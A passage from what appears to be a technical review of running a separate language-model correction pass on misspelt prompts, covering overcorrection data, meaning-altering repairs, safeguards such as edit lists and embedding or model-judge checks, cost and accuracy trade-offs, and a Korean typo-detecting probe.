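|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 29.4% | 64 | 153 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 19.8% | 62 | 249 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.8% | 36.0% | 54 | 95 |

For every 100 errors in the web text, Llama 3.1 8B fixed about 62 and made about 249 changes that the human correctors hadn't made. On BEA-2019, it would have made about 56 such changes per 100 errors. The model could have behaved the same way on both collections. If it makes unneeded edits at a steady rate per page, they make up a larger share of its edits on pages with fewer real errors. Most chatbot prompts contain few errors, so the web text is the better guide to how a repair pass would perform on them.

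These figures overstate the harm, because an edit can differ from the reference and still be good. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,730 corrections in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o departed from the reference. Two language models judged the corrections, and people settled their disagreements. The final judgments favoured GPT-4o's version in 35.6% of cases and the reference in 26.2%, and rated the two equally valid in the rest. If the same 26.2% applied to Llama's 249 extra edits, about 65 would be worse than the reference, or roughly one for every error Llama fixed. The true share could be quite different, since the model and the text are not the same.

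Even a favourable verdict doesn't show that an edit is safe in a repair pass, because the judges were choosing the better correction of a learner's sentence. An edit can improve the English of a question and still lose the meaning its writer intended.

The kind of edit matters a lot. For each kind, Labib and colleagues also report a "false insertion rate", which appears to be the share of a model's edits that are not in the reference. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were fine-tuned for this test, but DeepSeek-V3 was not.

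| Kind of edit | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling | 6.7% | 6.0% | 11.1% |
| Replacing a noun | 30.2% | 32.2% | 53.4% |
| Adding an adverb | 52.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |

All three models also fixed about 95% of the spelling errors, so a repair pass that only corrected misspellings would be fairly safe, at least for common words. The danger comes from the model's other edits, which can change nouns, and nouns often determine what a question is about.

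It is hard to confine a model to one kind of edit. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) used Llama 3 70B only to remove surplus spaces from sentences that people had already corrected. The model changed something else in fewer than 10% of them. Most of these unrequested changes seemed to fix real errors that the annotators had missed.

An explicit warning isn't dependable either. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025), overall performance fell when GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini were prompted to avoid both unnecessary changes and missed errors in text that another model had deliberately overcorrected.

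Overcorrection can be much worse outside the major languages. *Encode Errors* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, with randomly chosen worked examples in the prompt. About half of the model's edits matched the reference in English (49.2%) and German (51.8%), but only 6.5% did in Estonian. The paper also reports a stronger tendency to overcorrect in languages with little training data, such as Romanian. The earlier results for Bengali suggest that speakers of these languages may also have the most to gain from typo repair.

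Errors in scanned text resemble typos more closely than grammatical errors do, because they affect individual letters and the corrector has to recover a particular original. Fonseca Cacho had Qwen3-8B rewrite historical texts in which 2.75% of characters were wrong, which lowered the error rate to 2.47%. When he used the correct transcripts to undo every edit that didn't touch a real error, the rate fell to 2.29%. The model's unnecessary edits had cancelled about two-fifths of the improvement from its other edits.

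Newer models do less damage of this kind. Ehrmann and colleagues' competition used a preference score, the share of texts that correction improved minus the share it made worse. In Fonseca Cacho's experiments on the competition's test texts, five models from Qwen3-8B to Qwen2.5-72B scored between 0.49 and 0.71, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.77 without special training. At a score of 0.77, correction made at most about 11% of the texts worse, compared with at most about 25% at 0.49. Ehrmann and colleagues still found overcorrection to be a recurring problem on texts with few errors, the kind most like ordinary prompts.

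*A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) is harsher, concluding that correction by language models is counterproductive for scholars who need a faithful copy. The models didn't consistently improve the scanned text, and they introduced errors and added comments despite carefully written prompts. The researchers' measure counts every departure from the original as an error, including harmless ones, but a model answering a user's question also needs a fairly faithful copy of it.

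Correcting speech transcripts involves a similar trade-off. Even Fang and colleagues' most careful procedure damaged about one correct sentence for every four faulty ones it fixed.

### A separate corrector on Korean questions

These studies measure the corrected text, not the answers that a second run would give. Lee and Lee measured the answers in August 2026. They ran Korean exam questions through KoGEC, a translation model fine-tuned to correct errors in Korean, before passing them to four language models. None of the four models repaired its own input, so this isn't self-correction. The results show what can go wrong when any corrector comes first, but not how well the four models would have corrected the questions.

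Lee and Lee show three examples. KoGEC fully restored a question about the cost of tangible assets. It returned a question about stock dividends with every typo still in place, probably because most of the typos had produced valid syllables. In the third question, "Which description of accounting information is incorrect?", typos had broken many of the syllables into separate letters. KoGEC returned something close to "Which description of information is incorrect?", which keeps the negation but no longer mentions accounting.

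The table shows accuracy, in per cent, when the typist hit a neighbouring key and entered the wrong letter within a syllable.

| Model | Change on clean questions | Typos, no correction | Typos, after KoGEC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5 2.4B | 0.0 | 39.1 | 38.5 | −0.6 |
| EXAONE-3.5 7.8B | 0.0 | 43.7 | 42.7 | −1.0 |
| A.X-3.1 Light | 0.0 | 46.2 | 45.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | 46.8 | 46.3 | −0.5 |

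These small falls in accuracy mean that KoGEC's changes spoiled more answers than they rescued. If KoGEC had only missed these typos, the models would have received the same questions as before and accuracy would have stayed the same. Each typo figure covers 35,030 questions at five typo rates, or 175,150 misspelt questions per model. A drop of 1.2 points therefore means about 2,100 more answers spoiled than rescued, and the total number spoiled could be much higher.

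Other typos gave similar results. Across the four kinds that affect letters within a syllable, KoGEC lowered accuracy in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and typo. The largest drop was 2.2 points, for A.X-3.1 Light on text with swapped letters.

KoGEC barely affected accuracy on clean exam questions, but it caused harm where there were real errors and it had to guess the correction. In Wang and colleagues' test, by contrast, Mistral did most harm to questions that needed no correction. A repair pass can fail in either way, so a developer who tests it only on clean text or only on misspelt text could miss the problem.

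KoGEC failed completely on mathematics. It produced empty output or repeated the same text, even when the question contained no typos, and Lee and Lee left it out of their mathematics results. Although serious, this failure is much easier to notice than the missing word "accounting".

### Why altered questions go unseen

A typo leaves traces in a model's internal states, which Lee and Lee used to detect typos. Their detector worked best when swapped letters broke a syllable apart and worst when the final consonant was missing, which always leaves a valid syllable. When repair alters a question, every word in the result is valid and the sentence fits together, so such a detector would presumably find little or nothing, although Lee and Lee didn't test it on repaired text.

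A model that reasons about the misspelt question in a single run can check its repair against the original, which a separate answer pass can't do. In one of Lee and Lee's examples, Qwen3-4B received a badly broken question about which device is *not* used to enter data into a computer. It wrote out its reconstruction, including the "not", and then worked through the options. The original was still in its input, and a reader of the response could compare the reconstruction with it.

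In a two-pass pipeline, whether the user notices an altered question depends on how strange the answer looks. An engineer who asks the price of a calender and is told ten pounds will realise something has gone wrong. But a list of plants safe for cats looks much like a list of unsafe ones, and a short answer may not repeat the word that would reveal the difference.

Developers have a different problem, because they can't tell from average accuracy whether a corrector has changed the questions being asked. Suppose two correctors each process 1,000 misspelt questions, 700 of which the model would have answered correctly without repair.

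| | Corrector A | Corrector B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without repair | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong answers that repair puts right | 40 | 90 |
| Right answers that repair spoils | 0 | 50 |
| Right after repair | 740 | 740 |

Corrector A misses many typos. Corrector B fixes more of them but turns 50 good questions into bad ones. Both raise accuracy from 70% to 74%, and if they score the same on clean questions, they also have the same performance drop rate.

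In Fonseca Cacho's results on the development texts, Mistral-Small-24B made 12,240 helpful edits, about twice as many as Qwen3-8B's 6,084. Yet the two models left almost the same share of characters wrong, at 2.51% and 2.45%, because Mistral's harmful edits offset its advantage.

A model can also choose the right answer after the repair has altered the question, and this still counts as a success when accuracy is measured. On a four-choice test, guessing is right about a quarter of the time. Lee and Lee also left the answer choices intact, so a model that received the question without "accounting" might have inferred the subject from them, which it couldn't do with a user's open question.

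Judging the repaired text directly doesn't solve the problem if the grading categories are too broad. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 no worked examples, graders rejected 38 of its English corrections. The graders failed a correction if it left an error in place or substantially changed the meaning, so the 38 could all be questions with harmless leftover errors, or they could all be altered questions.

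### What a direct measurement would need

To measure this directly, researchers need questions whose intended meaning they know. They can add typos to clean questions and keep the originals, or collect natural typos and ask the writers what they meant. The second method is slower, but it is the only way to settle a case like "now safe".

People would then compare each repaired question with the intended one, without seeing the answers, and record separately whether a typo survived and whether the meaning changed. Both can happen in the same question. The altered-question rate is the number of questions whose meaning changed divided by the number of questions repaired. It should be reported separately for clean and misspelt questions, since KoGEC and Mistral made mistakes on different ones.

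Counting changed characters can't replace this comparison, though it would take less compute. Dropping "not" removes three letters and reverses a question's meaning. Changing "What's the capital of France?" to "Which city is the French capital?" alters most of the sentence but keeps its meaning.

Running the answer pass on three versions of each question (as intended, as typed and as repaired) would show how much the alterations reduce accuracy. The most informative cases are questions the model answers correctly as typed but wrongly as repaired, because the repair caused the error.

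The test questions also have to include text where a correction could change the meaning. Typo generators often leave numbers, short words and negations unchanged, and a random sample of prompts may contain few rare terms, dialect sentences or quoted errors. A test without these could find no altered questions only because the corrector had few chances to alter one.

Finally, the sample has to be large. If researchers check n questions and find no alterations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that a repair pass alters fewer than one question in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 questions with no alterations. Agrawal and colleagues' test had only 18 instructions, and a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of about 15%, even if no text is altered.

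## Checks that keep the repaired question faithful

A pipeline can guard against altered questions before, during, or after the repair, or when the model answers. Suppose a drug is safe at 15 mg and dangerous at 50 mg, and a user asks, "Which dose is not safe, 15 mg or 50 mg?" The repair changes one letter and returns "Which dose is now safe, 15 mg or 50 mg?" The user needed the answer 50 mg, but the model answers 15 mg, which is correct for the altered question.

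| Safeguard | Does it stop "not" becoming "now"? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy numbers, names, code and quotations unchanged | No | Almost none |
| Let the model edit only words missing from a dictionary | Yes | Almost none |
| Ask for minimal edits | No | More errors left in place |
| Inspect a list of edits | Yes, with a rule about negations | Almost none |
| Keep only edits that recur in eight repairs | Only if some of the repairs keep "not" | Seven more repair runs |
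| Limit the edit distance | No | Almost none |
| Compare embeddings | Probably not | Two runs of a small model |
| Have a model judge the meaning | Possibly | One more run |
| Give the answer pass both versions | Possibly | A longer prompt |
| Answer both versions and compare | Only if the answers differ | One more answer run |
| Show the user the corrected text | Only if the user notices | The user's attention |
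| Ask what the user meant | Yes, if something triggers the question | A delay and an extra message |

These verdicts follow from how each check works, not from tests on typos. Wang and colleagues, Lee and Lee, and Agrawal and colleagues all sent the repaired text straight to the answer pass. Agrawal and colleagues' only safeguard was the list of protected words in their repair prompt. None of the three teams tested an edit limit, an embedding check, a model judge, a comparison of answers to the original and repaired text, or a question to the user. Most of the evidence for these checks comes from grammar correction, privacy software and monitoring of automated agents.

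### Deciding what the model may change

Privacy software already hides parts of a prompt from a model and restores them later. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a design in which the software finds personal details using the service's own customer records, text patterns and a program that recognises names. It replaces each detail with a label such as "PERSON_1", sends the labelled text to the model, and can put the real values back in the output.

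A repair pipeline could treat numbers the same way. The repair pass would receive "Which dose is not safe, NUMBER_1 mg or NUMBER_2 mg?" and couldn't turn 15 into 50, but it could still change "not". Labels also remove context that helps the model repair the surrounding words, such as the name of a drug. A simpler option is to leave the text intact and check after the repair that every protected string is still there, in the same order.

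Protecting quotations depends on recognising them. Many people paste a suspicious email without quotation marks, and then nothing separates its misspellings from their own.

Mistakes in a protected list can also go unnoticed. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant for a government agency, whose developers masked usernames in its document collection. Two common Romanian words got into the username list, and the software masked them everywhere for eleven days. This degraded about 3,000 passages before one turned up in a search and revealed the problem. A repair pipeline would put the words back afterward, so the harm would be smaller, but the repair pass would still have to correct text with unnecessary gaps in it.

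A stricter approach locks the whole text except for marked words. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to return only the replacements for numbered gaps in a template. If software inserts the replacements, the model cannot change anything else. For typos, the software could mark only words that are missing from a dictionary. Every word in the dose question is in the dictionary, so the pipeline would skip the repair and leave "not" in place.

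This works only because the writer spelled "not" correctly. If they had typed "noy", the software would have marked it, and the model could still have chosen "now". Typos that form real words cause the opposite problem, because the software never marks them. Soman and Ranjani (2023), in *Observations on LLMs for Telecom Domain*, tested chatbots with questions about "let bands", a misspelling of LTE, the mobile network standard. "Let" is in every dictionary, so this approach would stop the model from correcting it. Another question misspelled IPSec, a security protocol, as "ispec". A general dictionary would flag both "ispec" and "IPSec", so a specialist service would also need its own glossary.

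### Making fewer and smaller edits

Grammar correction researchers have tried to stop models from rewriting by asking for the smallest possible change. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, compared prompts on seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro. With a plain prompt, they asked for a corrected version of the sentence. With a stricter one, they told the model to "Make MINIMAL, PRECISE edits to fix errors" and banned paraphrasing and style changes.

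The stricter prompt made the models' edits more accurate but lowered recall by 6 to 22 percentage points. For every 100 errors in the text, Qwen3-8B made about 21 unneeded or wrong edits instead of 57, but it fixed only 28 errors instead of 47. (The figures for unneeded or wrong edits are calculated from the published precision and recall.) Adding eight worked examples restored some of the lost recall in six of the seven models. The test used learners' essays, which contain many grammatical errors, so a prompt aimed only at misspellings might lose less recall.

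With a further refined prompt and several sentences in each input, Gemini 3.1-Pro scored 78.3 on a standard test, against 78.7 for the best fine-tuned single model. A developer who can't train a model may therefore still get restrained corrections by prompting one. This doesn't help with the dose question, though, because changing one letter is already a minimal edit.

A model can also return a list of edits instead of a new text. *Predicting Compact Phrasal Rewrites with Large Language Models for ASR Post Editing* (2025) describes a format for correcting speech transcripts that lists the position of each phrase to replace, then its replacement. In the dose question, the list would contain one item, replacing the fourth word with "now". Such lists are short. In an example from *Reducing Sequence Length by Predicting Edit Operations with Large Language Models* (2023), the model produced 3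 tokens instead of 23. But that system needed training, and Goto and colleagues note that another team couldn't reproduce the method.

The main safety benefit is that software can inspect each edit before applying it. It could hold back any edit that adds, removes or changes a negation, a number or a unit, which would stop "not" from becoming "now". It would also hold back the correct repair of "nto" to "not", so these edits need review rather than automatic rejection. The rule wouldn't catch a change from "hypotension" to "hypertension" unless the developer had listed those words too. The model doesn't have to list its edits, because software can find them by comparing the typed and repaired texts.

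Goto and colleagues had a model correct each sentence eight times, with some randomness, and extracted the edits in this way. They kept only the edits that appeared in a minimum number of the eight versions, which they chose using separate data. For web text, which contains few errors, the best minimum was all eight. The table shows the results per 100 errors in the web text, again calculated from precision and recall.

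| Model | Errors fixed, one repair | Errors fixed, vote | Other edits, one repair | Other edits, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 64 | 52 | 153 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 33 | 249 | 54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54 | 47 | 95 | 65 |

Voting removed between a third and four-fifths of the other edits. Voting works because the model's optional rewordings vary from one attempt to the next, while its corrections of clear errors tend to recur. A wrong correction that the model strongly favours will recur too. If it changes "calender" to "calendar" in 91% of its attempts, the probability from the earlier invented example, all eight versions will contain the change about 47% of the time (0.91⁸). With a threshold of six out of eight, the wrong edit would survive 97% of the time.

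### Comparing the two texts

An edit limit rejects a repair that changes too many characters. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. A limit can catch dropped clauses, added comments and runaway repetition, but not the dose error, which has a distance of 1. Repairing "nto" to "not" has a distance of 2, so a limit of 1 would block that repair and still allow the dose error. A strict limit also blocks more repairs in badly garbled text, which needs them most.

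Embeddings seem better suited to the task because they are meant to represent meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and software compares two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check of this kind in a working agent system. The check was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction scored below 0.60 against the original. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in a longer instruction gave a score of 0.96.

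A higher threshold wouldn't have solved this. The harmful rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993. Even with a threshold tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and faithful rewrites) was at most 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The check did worst on rewrites that changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should", which usually scored higher than faithful ones.

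The test was small, and one person labelled the examples. Frias also found that the two best embedding configurations could often distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared the same proportion of words with the original. But using the audit's best configuration in the existing check didn't help on separately written text.

Other tests show the same weakness with negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar, and the ninth gave a tie. Over a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation about 77% of the time. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example closer to typo repair, in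 which both changes are small. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. An earlier paper, *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), reported higher average scores for negated sentences than for pairs that experts considered highly similar.

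Embeddings are no better at detecting changed numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number. The models ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time, and 52.5% of the time for two-digit whole numbers, where guessing would score 50%. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found that similarity between measurements depends heavily on how the digits look. In two widely used models, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Comparing the digits directly would catch every changed number with almost no computation, so there is little reason to use embeddings for this in a repair pipeline.

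These tests all used correctly spelled text. In a repair pipeline, the typo itself may also change the embedding, so a good repair could score lower than a harmful change to a correct word. Agrawal and colleagues compared misspelt instructions with their clean originals, which a live pipeline doesn't have. The lower the similarity, the more accuracy the model tended to lose (a correlation of −0.695 for character edits).

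A specially trained encoder might do better. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes one trained to place a sentence further from its negation than from its paraphrases. It would still need testing on real-word errors such as "now" for "not".

### Having a model judge the repair

A language model can compare the original and repaired questions directly, and current models detect negation in short texts. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had seven models score the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100. When one text was a single sentence and the other its negation, average scores ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. So a check that flags scores below 80, for example, would catch the average negated sentence with any of these models.

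Changes in meaning are harder to detect in longer texts. When one sentence was negated in a text of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of at least 90, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. Removing the descriptions of each score range from the instructions raised Gemma's average score for negated texts from 81 to 91. A developer would therefore need to test the cutoff for each combination of model and prompt, and it may help to show the judge only the sentence that changed. All seven models also gave higher scores when a name was changed than when a sentence was negated, and higher scores still when "and" replaced "or".

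Even the single-sentence results may not apply to the dose question. Aksoy and colleagues always negated a sentence by inserting "not", and they acknowledge that the models may simply treat any added "not" as a major change. The harmful repair instead removes "not" and adds a different word.

A model is also a weak judge of its own repairs because the same assumptions affect both tasks. If it changed "calender" to "calendar" because it rated the machine an unlikely subject, it will probably classify the change as a correction. Showing it the original helps only if it reassesses how likely the machine is. Fang and colleagues' procedure included a final check by the same model but still damaged some correct sentences. A different model may make different mistakes, but two models trained on similar text will both favor "calendar".

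### Using the original when answering

When the model answers, it can receive both the original question and the repaired one, as in the two-step version of *Rephrase and Respond*. It then has a clean copy to work from, and if the repair dropped a word such as "not", the model can still find it in the original. The prompt should specify which version takes priority if they differ in meaning. Including both versions adds little text for a short question but nearly doubles the input for a long document.

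Keeping the original question in the input doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In Zhuo and colleagues' test, Qwen3-30B had the noisy original in its input but solved fewer than half of the problems it had rewritten wrongly. Those problems may have been harder than the rest.

Another option is to answer each version separately and compare the results. For the dose question, a competent model would answer 50 mg to the original and 15 mg to the repaired version, and the difference would reveal the problem. But if the model overlooks "not" in the original, it will answer 15 mg both times.

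*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among cases where the model answered the ordinary question correctly, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer to the negated one about 40% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 52% and Llama 3.1 8B 71%. The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. If a repair pass removed "not" from questions like these, comparing the answers before and after repair would miss the change in the same share of cases. The rate could be different for a choice between two doses, but matching answers don't prove that the repair was faithful.

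Disagreement between the two answers is also hard to interpret, because a useful repair is supposed to change a wrong answer. In the earlier invented example, Corrector B corrected 90 wrong answers and spoiled 50 right ones, and a comparison would flag all 140. If the pipeline always returned the answer to the original question when the two differed, its output would always match that of a system with no repair, since the answers are the same in every other case. A disagreement is useful only if it triggers another step, such as trying a stronger model or asking the user a question.

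### Involving the user

Showing the corrected text takes almost no computation. The system could write "Answering: Which dose is now safe, 15 mg or 50 mg?" above its reply, which gives the user a chance to spot the change, though many won't. Aksoy and colleagues cite experiments in which people overlooked changes of meaning in otherwise coherent text, including a story whose main character had turned into an inanimate object. Highlighting the changed word should help, and so should restating the condition in the answer, because "15 mg is now safe" is easier to recognise as a mistake than "15 mg". Neither helps when the output goes to another program and nobody reads it.

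A clarifying question, such as "Did you mean 'not safe' or 'now safe'?", lets the writer say which wording they meant. This is especially useful when both readings are plausible, because more computation can't recover an intention that isn't clear from the text. The benchmark tests by Agrawal, Wang, Lee and their colleagues involved no users, so they don't measure how often people would notice a displayed correction or how many questions they would tolerate.

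The system also needs a signal for when to ask the user what they meant, because the repaired text contains no sign of doubt if the repair pass always chooses "now". It could ask when an edit changes a negation, number or unit, when a vote among several repairs is split, or when the two answers differ. Asking every time would be tiresome, so the decision should depend on the likely harm. With the invented figures for "calender", changing the word has about a 9% chance of altering the user's question. Asking is then better than changing the word silently if an altered question is more than about 11.5 times as bad as the interruption, as it almost certainly is when the question is about a dangerous dose.

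## What the second pass costs and when one pass is enough

A repair pass runs the model a second time. This can much more than double the cost of an answer or barely increase it, depending mainly on how long the answer is.

### Tokens and delay

Suppose an input token costs one unit and an output token costs five. If a user types a 200-token question and the repair prompt adds 150 tokens, the repair pass reads 350 tokens and writes the 200-token question out again, so it costs 350 + 5 × 200 = 1,350 units. An answer pass that reads the corrected question and writes L tokens costs 200 + 5L units.

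| Length of answer | Cost without repair | Cost with repair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 240 | 1,590 | 6.6 |
| 230 tokens | 1,350 | 2,700 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 tokens | 10,200 | 11,550 | 1.13 |

Adding a repair pass doubles the compute only when the answer is about 230 tokens long. The relative increase is much larger for a system that returns a single label than for one that writes long reports.

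Most of the 1,350 units come from writing out the question. If the repair pass returned only a 10-token list of edits, it would cost 400 units, and the 8-token answer would cost 2.7 times as much as it would without repair, instead of 6.6 times. If the user pastes in a 10,000-token contract and wants a 300-token answer, repairing the whole input raises the total cost about sixfold. If the model reasons for 500 tokens before correcting the question, and the service charges for those tokens as output, the repair costs another 2,500 units. A vote over eight repairs would roughly double the cost of even the 2,000-token answer.

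The repair pass also delays the answer, which can't start until the repair is finished. At 100 tokens a second, writing out a 200-token question takes two seconds. That is only a tenth of the 20 seconds needed for a 2,000-token answer, but a user who reads the answer as it appears waits two seconds longer for the first word. The software could start answering the original question during the repair and keep that answer if the repair changes nothing. A long answer to a question without typos would then finish with no added delay. If the repair did change something, the software would have to discard up to 200 tokens of answer, at a cost of about 1,200 units.

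A smaller corrector reduces cost and delay. At a tenth of the price per token, repair would cost 135 units, or 56% of the cost of the 8-token answer and 1.3% of the cost of the long answer. But a small corrector usually needs training on suitable text, and the developer has to run a second model. If it wrongly changes even a few more questions, the harm could outweigh the savings.

Repair is cheapest when the instruction is fixed, because the cost is spread over every item that uses it. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, a single instruction served the roughly 5,500 items in QNLI. At the prices above, five rounds of repair on a 200-token instruction would cost 6,750 units, or about 1.2 units per item, so there is little reason not to repair a fixed instruction.

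### The net gain in accuracy

Whether repair improves accuracy depends on how often it helps and how often it does damage. The calculation needs seven quantities:

- p is the share of questions that contain typos.
- A, B and C are the model's accuracy on clean, misspelt and altered questions.
- r is the chance that repair fully restores a misspelt question.
- q is the chance that repair alters the meaning of a misspelt question.
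- h is the chance that repair alters the meaning of a clean question.

Without repair, average accuracy is pB + (1 − p)A. With repair, a misspelt question has accuracy A if the repair restores it, C if the repair alters it, and B if the typo remains. Its expected accuracy is therefore

rA + qC + (1 − r − q)B = B + r(A − B) − q(B − C)

A clean question has expected accuracy A − h(A − C), because repair can only leave it alone or damage it. Subtracting the accuracy without repair gives

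net gain = p[r(A − B) − q(B − C)] − (1 − p)h(A − C)

Suppose A is 0.80, B is 0.72, C is 0.30, r is 0.8, q is 0.02 and h is 0.01. The expression in square brackets is then 0.0556, and h(A − C) is 0.005. Repair gains 1.9 percentage points if 40% of questions contain typos, but loses 0.2 points if only 5% do. The break-even share is about 8%.

The table changes one figure at a time. All the figures are illustrative, and the results are in percentage points.

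| Case | 40% of questions misspelt | 5% misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| As above | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Repair alters fewer clean questions (h = 0.002) | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Repair alters more misspelt questions (q = 0.10) | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Typos do less harm (B = 0.78) | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The last row matters most for English, where ordinary typos often lower scores by only a few points. If scores are two points lower on misspelt questions than on clean ones, a corrector that restores 80% of misspelt questions brings no gain, even when 40% of all questions need correcting.

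Altered questions reduce the benefit so much because each one loses much more accuracy than a restored question gains. In the first case, altering one clean question cancels the benefit of restoring about six misspelt ones (0.50 ÷ 0.08). An h of 0.01 may also be too low for a weak corrector. In Wang and colleagues' test, Mistral-7B lost 3.8 points by "correcting" clean exam questions. If it could only guess the answers to the questions it altered, it must have altered about 15% of the total.

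The formula probably overstates the gain because it assumes that the repair pass is equally likely to fix harmful and harmless typos. A model may easily correct "pregnamcy", but it could also have answered the question without the correction. Typos that cause wrong answers are likely to be harder to correct.

Even a real gain may not be worth the cost. With a gain of 1.9 points, the service runs about 52 repairs for each additional right answer. Those repairs cost as much as 290 of the 8-token answers, or about seven of the 2,000-token ones.

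### Repairing only when it seems necessary

Routing means deciding for each input whether to use extra computation on it. Suppose a detector sends 90% of misspelt questions and 15% of clean ones to the repair pass. With the original figures and typos in 5% of questions, the loss of 0.2 points becomes a gain of 0.2 points, because most clean questions skip the repair pass. About 19% of all questions would go through it.

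Lee and Lee built such a detector for Korean in August 2026. Their system, Typo-Aware Chain-of-Thought (TACoT), uses it to decide when a model should reason step by step, rather than when to repair the text.

The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each number in one of the model's hidden states and adds up the results. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token at a particular layer. Lee and Lee used the state of the last token in the prompt, because it can draw on everything before it. To choose a layer, they compared clean and misspelt versions of 176 general-knowledge questions, using

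separation = (distance between the two averages)² ÷ (spread of clean states + spread of misspelt states)

They picked a layer where this score peaked, which was layer 9 or 10 in three models and layer 18 in Qwen3-4B.

They then trained the probe on three kinds of typo, such as wrong, repeated and transposed letters, and tested whether it could detect the fourth in a different set of questions. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.905 to 0.943 across the four models. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random misspelt question a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 with typos in 5% of syllables, and from 0.98 to almost 1 at 25%. The 5% results are the better guide to a question with only a typo or two.

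The probe does more than detect questions the model is about to get wrong. Lee and Lee found that typos shifted the hidden states in much the same direction whether or not the model answered correctly, and that this direction differed from the one that separated right from wrong answers on clean questions.

In TACoT, the model answers directly if the probe's score is below a threshold. Otherwise, it receives a prompt with a warning about typos and an instruction to work out the meaning step by step. The threshold maximises the share of misspelt questions caught minus the share of clean questions flagged by mistake. This criterion doesn't account for how rare typos are or how much computation the reasoning takes, so a service with mostly clean questions might do better with a higher threshold.

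### What step-by-step reasoning recovers

The table shows percentage accuracy on the Korean exam questions. The columns for misspelt questions show averages of the published results for the four kinds of typo that affect letters within a syllable.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, always reason | Clean, TACoT | Misspelt, direct | Misspelt, always reason | Misspelt, TACoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
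| EXAONE-3.5 2.4B | 41.9 | 45.2 | 42.6 | 39.3 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| EXAONE-3.5 7.8B | 47.2 | 49.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 | 46.6 | 46.2 |
| A.X-3.1 Light | 49.5 | 57.1 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5 | 53.7 | 50.6 | 47.2 | 48.5 | 48.0 |

On misspelt questions, TACoT kept between 57% and 87% of the gain from always reasoning while using about 37% fewer output tokens. The reduction ranged from 26% for the smaller EXAONE model to 49% for A.X-3.1 Light. It should be larger in ordinary use, where fewer questions contain typos.

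But reasoning helped clean questions about as much as misspelt ones, and TACoT loses almost all of that benefit. In three of the four models, reasoning on every question widened the gap between clean and misspelt questions. Reasoning therefore seems to improve answers in general more than it undoes the harm from typos.

Lee and Lee's examples show both effects. In a question about measuring instruments, a typo broke up the Korean word for "screw", and EXAONE-2.4B answered "vernier calipers". When it reasoned, it identified the misspelt word and correctly chose the micrometer. In another example, EXAONE-7.8B had to multiply a 2 km survey route by 1/5,000. It answered correctly only when it reasoned, but working through the arithmetic would probably have helped even without typos.

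*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The team, which is not the one that introduced the performance drop rate, tested the model on 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. Swapping two letters in 10% of the words lowered accuracy from 42% to 40% when the model answered directly, and from 90% to 70% when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning was still clearly better for misspelt problems, but it increased the accuracy lost to typos from 2 points to 20.

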